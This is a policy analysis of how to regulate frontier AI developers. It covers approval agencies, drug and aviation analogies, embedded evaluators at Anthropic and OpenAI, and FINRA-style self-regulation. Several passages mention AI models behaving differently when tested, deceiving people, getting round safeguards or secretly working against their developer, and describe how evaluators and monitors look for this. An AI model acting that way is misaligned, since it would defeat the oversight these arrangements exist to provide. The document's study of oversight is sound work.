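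Fees may not be the cause of rushed drug approvals. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li reported in 2021 that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, although no formal deadline falls then. Drugs approved during these surges also had more adverse effects. Reviewers who hurry to finish work before a holiday are not captured by industry, but their haste can do as much damage as capture.

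Defenders of the fees point out that the money paid for many more reviewers. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2002 that approval times for standard drugs had roughly halved since 1993. The share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had risen only slightly, from 3.1% before the fees to 3.5% after. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

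Both sides can be right, since hiring reviewers and imposing deadlines are separate policies that Congress happened to combine. Research by Carpenter and others in 2003 suggested that the number of staff determined how fast the FDA worked, and whether fees or taxes paid them mattered little. A government could therefore charge AI developers fees to pay for reviewers without letting the developers negotiate the timetable. It could also let a reviewer pause the deadline while an important question remained unanswered.

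### Proposals for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes an agency modelled on the FAA. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Officials or private organisations authorised by the government could run the tests, and the government could block or reverse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this proposal with OpenAI's plan, in which the evaluator cannot block a release.

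Anthropic (2026) published the detailed version as its *Advanced AI Framework*, which resembles the FAA less than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airline can't fly an uncertified aircraft, but the framework has no clear stage at which a developer waits for permission. The agency would review published reports and act on four kinds of violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Axios describes Amodei as wanting the agency to have the power to block a release from the first day, whereas Anthropic tells policymakers they could begin with a "lighter-touch model".

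One optional safeguard in the framework would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If its engineers found that a model could break into hospital computers but the outside evaluator had missed this, the agency could not seek a remedy without showing that one of the listed violations had occurred. A government that hired good engineers would be foolish to adopt this option, because it would be paying for expertise that the agency could not act on.

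MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican. The bill would require developers to wait while the NSA examines whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. The bill therefore combines approval before release with the security-agency model, and its reviews would have the same problems of secrecy as that model. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

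If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway. American drug law had a similar default between 1938 and 1962, when a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market only by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, and Congress then made companies wait for approval. Under a default like Gottheimer's, a developer could gain from slow reviews or from persuading legislators to underfund the reviewers.

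*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, goes furthest. It proposes turning the government's AI testing institute into an independent licensing agency outside the Commerce Department. A developer would need one licence to train a large model and another for each application of it, and large data centres would need their own. A training licence could catch dangers that arise before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, but reviewers would have to judge a plan for a model that did not yet exist. The agency would also ban some capabilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems. That ban would disrupt current practice, since Amodei says AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. ControlAI suggests copying the FDA's fees "to ensure prompt regulatory action", but those fees have the most worrying safety record of any part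 of the FDA's system.

In December 2026 Ramzanali and Lenhart called on Congress to create a broader expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, protect data and encourage competition. They argue that rules for a few frontier companies would not reach the cloud, search and app markets that AI depends on. An agency responsible for competition would have reason to notice when a safety rule kept newcomers out. But with so many duties, it could put data protection ahead of model testing when its budget was short.

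In Persuasion, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama suspects that AI needs a specialised regulator because it is so unlike other industries. He thinks it was a mistake to have the Interstate Commerce Commission regulate trucking when its staff understood railroads, and he notes that aviation got its own agencies. One agency he names, the Civil Aeronautics Board, long kept new airlines out of the market, which suggests that specialisation does not protect against capture. Fukuyama is more persuasive when he warns that a government without enough capacity will outsource the work to private companies and so invite capture.

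In Britain, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a single independent AI regulator. High-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The committee's notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, points out that existing regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor stop them. The government has since declined to commit to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*).

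Some existing regulators would prefer a body that coordinates their work. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and that they told a committee of MPs that people who know a sector are best placed to regulate its uses of the technology. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, also worry that a central body would know too little about fields such as healthcare and law. This is a good argument for a hospital's diagnostic software, but a poor one for a frontier model that writes cyberattacks, because no sector regulator is equipped to test such a model. A sensible division would have the new body regulate frontier developers and leave most uses of AI to existing regulators.

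The table compares what would happen under the four most detailed proposals if the government did nothing.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | If the government did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An outside evaluator, possibly a government one later | The developer could apparently release the model |
| Gottheimer | The NSA | The developer could release the model after the deadline |
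| ControlAI | An independent licensing agency | The developer could not train a model above the threshold |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A single AI regulator | The developer could not release a high-risk system, if the law required approval for it |

### Where the drug comparison fails

Supporters of these proposals often want an "FDA for AI". The AI Now Institute admires the FDA's control over market entry but identifies several ways the comparison fails.

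A drug company triggers regulation when it markets a drug. AI has no equally clear trigger, because a company may use a model internally, sell access to it or adapt somebody else's. The institute notes that Walmart would be an AI company if developing any AI system for internal use counted. Thresholds of computing power solve part of the problem, but the institute objected that an American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations excluded every system then in operation. Anthropic and ControlAI now propose a threshold a tenth as high. Computing thresholds also do not account for how people use a model, which affects how dangerous it is.

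The US government has no general checkpoint at which it can stop an AI product. Cloud services that hold federal data need certification, but that requirement does not cover the rest of the industry. The FDA also has powers beyond approval that an AI agency would need Congress to grant. For example, it can ban a researcher who falsifies trial records from the drug industry, sometimes for life. The threat of a similar ban for hiding a test result would be harder for an AI executive to dismiss than a fine her employer could pay.

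Developers could challenge a new AI agency in court more easily than drug companies could challenge the FDA in the past, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Developers might also claim that rules on a model's output violate free speech. The agency would need a lot of computing power for its tests, and the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI products that it would have to regulate.

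These problems are mostly reasons to write the law carefully. Congress can state explicitly which decisions it is delegating, and a government can buy its own computers, as Britain has begun to do. Deciding who counts as an AI company is much easier if the agency covers only a few frontier developers.

### Approving models without a settled science

Critics object that an agency cannot approve models responsibly when nobody knows how to test them properly. Anthropic calls frontier AI evaluation a young discipline. The Institute for Security and Technology says OpenAI's plan depends on danger thresholds and assessors that mostly do not exist yet.

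The FDA began requiring proof that drugs worked before the science of testing them was mature. A 1962 law required companies to provide that proof through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but the agency did not define the phrase in detailed regulations until 1970. Companies had to run better trials because they could not sell drugs without them. An AI approval agency might push developers to improve their tests in the same way. It would also see results from every developer, which no single company does.

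Unlike a drug, an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so the agency should avoid certifying that a model is "safe". It could instead approve a model for particular users for six months, based on named tests, and state which dangers it had been unable to assess. It should probably begin with cyberattacks, where testers can see whether an attack succeeds, and be more cautious about claims that a model will never deceive its developer. A narrow approval would reassure the public less, which is appropriate when the evidence is weak.

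### The public pay gap

Most US civil servants on the general pay scale cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards at OpenAI averaged around $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that universities can't match the pay. An agency that can't hire engineers is likely to rely on developers' own staff, as the FAA did with Boeing.

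Agencies can sometimes recruit experts despite paying less than industry. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 and still recruited senior people from frontier developers, some of whom presumably value the mission or access to secret work. Governments can also make exceptions to their pay scales. A 2016 US law lets the FDA pay some scientists as much as the president's salary of $400,000.

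Matching industry salaries would cost less than it might seem, because the agency needs few specialists. Paying 200 of them $1 million each instead of $200,000 would cost an extra $160 million a year. If six frontier developers split that equally through a compulsory levy, each would pay about $27 million a year. The law should fix the levy in advance, so that no company could reduce its share or demand faster reviews in return for paying.

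High pay might also reduce the risk of capture. In 1974 Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying enforcement officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would have too much to lose by taking bribes. An AI reviewer paid $1 million would likewise have less reason to please a future employer. But the threat of dismissal deters only misconduct that somebody can detect, so the agency would also need a second team to check some of the approvals.

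Legislators may still refuse to pay. The head of Britain's equality regulator told the human-rights committee that its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut in real terms. A body in that position would lack the means to carry out new duties on AI.

### Queues and incumbents

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dismisses the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicts long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Chinese developers also face constraints, though different ones from those under discussion in Washington, and some services there already need a security assessment.

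Waiting for approval hurts small companies most. A developer with billions in revenue can sell its old model while the agency examines the new one, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. The conservative commentary newsletter amuse on X argues that an order to stop development could put a small developer out of business even if it later won its case, because its investors and engineers would have left by then.

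Exempting small companies removes most of this burden. Anthropic's framework covers developers that train models above a computing threshold and have either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. R Street's hypothetical start-up with $40 million would be exempt. The FDA similarly waives the fee for a small company's first drug application.

The exemption is risky because a small developer can still make a dangerous model. Anthropic concedes that the computing power needed to train one may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. The agency could give every developer a cheap, publicly funded initial test for the worst dangers, and require a full application only from those whose models did badly. It should also publish its waiting times for large and small companies, so that outsiders could check whether incumbents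 waited less.

### Political control

A president who controlled the approval agency could delay a critic's model and speed up a friend's. The White House's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes this a practical concern. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the June restriction on the company's models followed concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but also develops its own models. Jassy may have been right to raise his concerns, but the public could not see what he had said or how officials had checked it.

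ControlAI proposes a commission with staggered terms and members from both parties. This would make it harder, but not impossible, for one president to replace every member. The FTC has a similar structure, and President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Splitting appointments between the parties also does little to limit the influence of a company that has donated to both.

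Procedures protect against capture better than the choice of commissioners does. The agency could log every contact with companies and elected officials about a pending application, and publish its reasons for each decision with dangerous details removed. Anthropic suggests holding all models of equal capability to the same standard and letting developers challenge a decision quickly in court.

Courts can be slow, which is a serious weakness if a model is already helping people attack hospitals. Another of Anthropic's options would let the agency act at once against an imminent catastrophe, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under that rule, officials would have had to defend the June restriction to a judge to make it last, rather than settle the matter by private letter.

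## Examiners stationed inside AI companies

An approval agency reviews a model when the developer applies to release it. Under continuous supervision, officials watch the company itself, including how it trains, tests and uses models it may never release. American regulators have stationed examiners inside large banks and nuclear power plants for decades. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private evaluators in, on terms the companies negotiated themselves.

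### An examiner's work

Suppose a developer plans to run a thousand AI agents in a sealed test environment to measure how well they can hack. An official who checks compliance with specific rules can confirm that the company has a written containment policy. An official who approves products has no application to review, because the company isn't releasing anything. A supervisor can ask whether the containment works, who would notice if it failed, and whether that person is on duty at weekends.

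Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, defines supervision by two elements. Supervisors can gather non-public information outside the normal investigatory process, so they don't need to suspect a breach first. They can also use their own judgement about when and how to act on it. In the invented case, the work might go like this:

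1. The examiner has a desk, a pass and a login at the company. She reads the plan for the test and sits in on the meeting about it.
2. She asks for last month's alerts from the monitoring system and finds that nobody read the ones that arrived on Saturdays.
3. She tells the manager responsible. If nothing changes, her agency sends the board a private letter with a deadline.
4. If the deadline passes, the agency forbids such tests until somebody is monitoring them at all hours. It can fine the company for disobeying.

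American bank supervisors escalate in a similar way. They usually begin with "matters requiring attention", which are unpublished written notices to the bank, and can go as far as issuing a cease-and-desist order, imposing a fine or removing a manager. Wills likes this flexibility because it lets officials start with informal guidance and gives companies a reason to be open if openness earns them lighter treatment.

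Supervision can stall between a private warning and a formal order. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An AI law could reduce this danger by requiring a formal order after a second warning about the same problem, unless a senior official explains in writing why none is needed.

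### Dangers that arise before release

The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, but companies also use unreleased models for their own work. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, notes that a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised its first users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally for mathematics. He wants permanent oversight of developers as organisations, because many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, which are made months before a finished model reaches an approval agency.

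Outsiders with good access can learn about a company's internal use of AI. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). No test of a single model could have measured that speedup, because it depends on how engineers use all the company's models in their daily work.

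METR also checked Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider who saw only the published report could hardly have challenged the company on this point.

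### The GovAI case and its drawbacks

Wills proposes that the legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would first collect regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, then ask for more information if something worried them. Early on, they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also give safety-critical institutions time to prepare before a new capability became widely available.

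The main argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write. Supervision lets the government build expertise and an early-warning system while it holds off on rigid requirements. Schuett and colleagues also want regulators and third parties to watch developers closely while the rules are still broad. They assume that a regulator can judge a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules for them. This is plausible, since an examiner can notice that nobody reads the Saturday alerts even if no regulation anticipated the problem. Schuett and colleagues expect the rules to become more specific over time, which would gradually leave less to the examiners' discretion.

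Wills acknowledges several drawbacks. Officials with wide discretion can be arbitrary or biased, and companies may not know how to comply. Overzealous supervisors could block useful innovations, and their remit could grow until it distracted them from the most serious risks. Their access to company secrets would make them a target for hackers. They could also become too deferential to the companies, which Wills calls a weak form of capture. He considers this a particular danger where the industry pays much higher salaries than the government.

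He thinks none of these problems defeats the case for supervision, provided that the government designs the system carefully and hires the right people, which is a demanding condition. Published reasons and quick appeals could limit arbitrary decisions, but examiners' deference to the companies is harder to prevent because it comes from the same closeness that makes supervision useful.

### What daily contact does to an examiner

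An examiner who has lunch with the engineers hears about problems before anyone writes them down. She learns which logs are unreliable and which manager always says everything is fine. In the earlier formula's terms, she can reach more of the evidence (a) and understands more of it (u).

The same lunches can reduce her willingness to act (w). She may come to share the engineers' view of what is normal, which is cultural capture in Kwak's sense. She also needs them to keep talking to her, and they may tell her less after a harsh report. If she said nothing in the meeting where the company approved a test, she would also be criticising herself if she later called the test reckless. An inspector who visits twice a year avoids most of these pressures, but would probably never hear about the Saturday alerts.

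### A natural test with American banks

Comparing tough supervisors with lenient ones is usually misleading, because an agency may send its toughest people to its worst banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, avoids this problem by comparing state and federal supervisors, who take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a schedule fixed in advance. Both rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on the same scale, which covers factors such as capital, management and earnings.

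The fixed rotation makes this a strong test. It compares each bank with itself, so differences between good and bad banks don't affect the result, and neither the bank nor the supervisors can choose when the tougher examination happens. If ratings regularly worsen when the federal team arrives and recover when the state team returns, changes in the bank's condition are unlikely to be the reason.

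Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also behaved differently under federal supervision, reporting worse assets, lower profits and more capital to absorb losses. Leniency seems to have done harm, since states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid.

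The researchers linked the gap to state supervisors giving more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. A state official may hesitate to restrict a bank that lends to half the businesses in town. The study found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry, so a ban on such jobs would probably have done little to close the gap.

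Neither group was stationed inside the banks, so the study is only indirect evidence about resident examiners. It shows that officials rating the same company on the same scale can reach different verdicts, depending on their loyalties and the source of their budgets. California's financial dependence on AI companies could similarly influence a state supervisor's verdicts there. A government could copy the rotation by having two teams take turns assessing each developer and publishing how often they disagreed.

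### The New York Fed before and after the financial crisis

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks and assigns whole teams to single institutions. After the 2008 crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report, based on about two dozen interviews inside the New York Fed, found that staff were afraid to contradict their bosses, watered down their findings to reach consensus, and deferred too much to the banks. One employee reported seeing capture within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts and encouraging them to disagree.

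Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked on the team that supervised Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one, Fed staff had just questioned Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. A colleague worried that their questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. He suggested telling the company that they were curious, not necessarily critical.

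Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after seven months. It said it fired her because of her performance, and it categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, so her case never went to trial.

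The recordings come from one examiner on one team, and they do not show anyone doing Goldman a favour in return for something. Still, the colleague wanted to go easy on Goldman to protect the flow of information, which is a reason an honest examiner could have. The conversation took place more than two years after Beim's report, so knowing about the problem had evidently not been enough to fix it.

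### Resident nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, usually at least two. They have offices on site and can go almost anywhere without notice. The NRC limits an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years. It also forbids inspectors to own shares in the companies they oversee, and sends specialists from its regional offices to inspect the same plants.

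Extending the earlier formula shows how limiting an examiner's time at a company can help. In this invented example, an examiner can always access 90% of the evidence. She learns quickly at first and more slowly later, while her willingness to act keeps falling.

| Year at the company | Chance of recognising a breach (u) | Willingness to act (w) | Result (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
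| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

By her seventh year, the examiner acts on fewer breaches than a newcomer, although she understands the company far better. Rotating her every year would be wasteful, because she would leave just as she was becoming useful. The best time to move her depends on how much of her knowledge would still be useful in her next post. A nuclear inspector has to learn the pipes and practices of a particular plant, while much of what an AI examiner learns at Anthropic would probably help her at Google DeepMind. AI examiners should therefore move sooner than nuclear ones, perhaps every two or three years.

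Rotating inspectors does not protect the officials above them from capture. In autumn 2001 the NRC's staff prepared an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, because they suspected cracks in parts of the reactor. NRC headquarters then let the plant run until mid-February at its operator's request. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the operator financial harm, although the commission's chairman disputed this.

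### METR moves into Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". People who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

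The agreement with METR turned out better than those early talks suggested. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with "employee-like" access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these.

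Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

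Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report.

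Evaluators' funding also varies. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Its staff may do honest work, but their employer could lose a valuable partner if they write a damaging report.

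METR's November findings show how much redaction can matter even when an evaluator controls its conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. He also said that the assessment began before the embedding programme and was separate from it, so METR's new team may get better terms.

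His reason for the redactions is good, but outsiders cannot tell whether it covers all of them. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, which makes a second opinion more valuable. A government scientist with a legal right to read the full version could give that opinion without publishing anything useful to a competitor.

### OpenAI's shorter engagements

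OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers. But each assessor sees only what its own task requires:

- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR had proposed a broader survey.
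- Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

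The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that their access is nothing like the employee-level access Altman promised. The assessors cannot use Slack, where staff discuss their work, and can talk only to certain people. OpenAI has so far not assigned any of the four to check whether it follows its own safety commitments. He is right about the shortfall. Checking whether a company does what it claims to do is often the most useful thing a supervisor can do.

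Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company, which is hearing things that nobody has written down.

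Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, an engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs will hesitate to tell an assessor about a hidden problem. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if the developer could not punish people for what they said.

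### Private guests and public examiners

The table compares the two most detailed company agreements with the position of a public examiner at a large American bank.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Public bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the examiner | Anthropic | OpenAI | The supervisory agency |
| Basis for access | Agreement | Agreement | Law |
| What the examiner can see | Roughly what internal risk staff see, with three exceptions | Selected models, data, records and staff | The bank's books and records, and its staff |
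| What the public learns | Findings, with redactions | Two reports, with redactions | Formal orders, but few routine findings |
| What happens if the company ignores a warning | METR can publish its concerns | Apollo can publish its concerns | The agency can order changes and impose fines |

The private evaluators have the advantage that they can tell the public more than a bank examiner usually can. Bank supervisors keep routine findings secret partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank. An AI regulator also has secrets to protect, but it has no equivalent reason to hide, for example, that a developer ignored three warnings about its monitoring system.

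The private evaluators are weaker in the other respects. Publicity is their only sanction, and the need to keep their access can make them cautious. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A public supervisor ought to make such comparisons routinely, because they show which developer has fallen behind the others. Some of the leak controls that Reuters describes would make such comparisons harder. The companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

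Leicht wants the government to require developers to admit private evaluators. He thinks the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate developers itself, and that employees would stop posting in a Slack channel if officials joined it. He also considers permanent government officials inside private companies too intrusive. He expects evaluators to be bolder under a legal mandate because the company could no longer withdraw its invitation, but concedes that their familiarity with the company would remain a problem. To address this, he proposes rotating evaluators, training more of them and having the government oversee their work.

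The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators instead. Leicht's worry about silence is reasonable, but an examiner with a legal right to question people and read their messages does not depend entirely on the company's goodwill. Congress could also pair public examiners, who could demand records and order changes, with a private team such as METR, which would have a protected right to publish. The agency should choose the private team so that the developer cannot pick a friendly one.

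## Self-regulatory organisations funded by the industry

An industry can jointly fund a single private body whose inspections every company must accept, which stops companies from choosing their own examiners. American stockbrokers have worked under this kind of arrangement for decades, and the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury secretary both want to copy it for AI.

### How FINRA works

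The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that regulates brokers. In March 2025 it oversaw 3,298 firms and 628,392 people, according to InvestmentNews' *Is FINRA on the ropes?* (2025). A brokerage that deals with the public has to join FINRA, whereas a company can choose which stock exchange to list on. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

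Suppose brokers are selling an investment to pensioners, few of whom understand it. FINRA's staff draft a rule that requires a plain warning, and the board votes on it. The board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry. The SEC then invites comments and decides whether to approve the rule, which often takes a few months. A minor rule change takes effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.

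FINRA's examiners check whether firms follow the rule. If a broker has ignored it, FINRA can fine him, make him repay his customers, suspend him or bar him from the industry. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* points out that FINRA does little vetting of investments before they go on sale. A self-regulatory body for AI would spend much of its time testing products before release, so FINRA's record is a better guide to how it would treat its members than to how well it would test models.

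### Which powers rest on federal law

| Feature | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | The Securities Exchange Act |
| Fees | The Act allows reasonable charges, and FINRA files its fees with the SEC |
| Public majority on the board | SEC requirements and FINRA's by-laws (the Act itself guarantees only one seat for an outsider) |
| Rules | FINRA writes them, and the Act lets the SEC approve, change or delete them |
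| Access to records | A FINRA rule that binds members and their staff (FINRA cannot subpoena anyone else) |
| Penalties | The Act requires FINRA to discipline members and lets the SEC review its decisions |

*Between Contract and Command* (2026) argues that critics often treat FINRA as a public agency and overlook the contractual side of its authority. The contract has limits. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue a former member to collect a fine. The contract would also have little force without the law behind it, because a broker who disliked a penalty could then resign from FINRA and carry on trading.

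### The Hassabis proposal

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a US "Standards Body" under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry so that it could afford excellent engineers and large amounts of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he told Axios that independent members should be in the majority and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

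A new model would go through these steps:

1. The body compares the model's scores with a set of benchmarks. If they are high enough, the model counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
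4. After release, the developer and the body deal with any critical weaknesses that come to light.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would first write them in consultation with the developers, then learn to write secret ones that companies could not train a model to pass. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

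Hassabis does not explain who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. A developer that liked the voluntary system could argue in good faith for years that the tests weren't ready. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Fortune that the plan needs "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing (Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*). Congress could settle this by setting a date after which testing becomes compulsory unless the supervising agency publishes reasons for a delay. The plan also focuses on release, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in.

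### The Treasury plan

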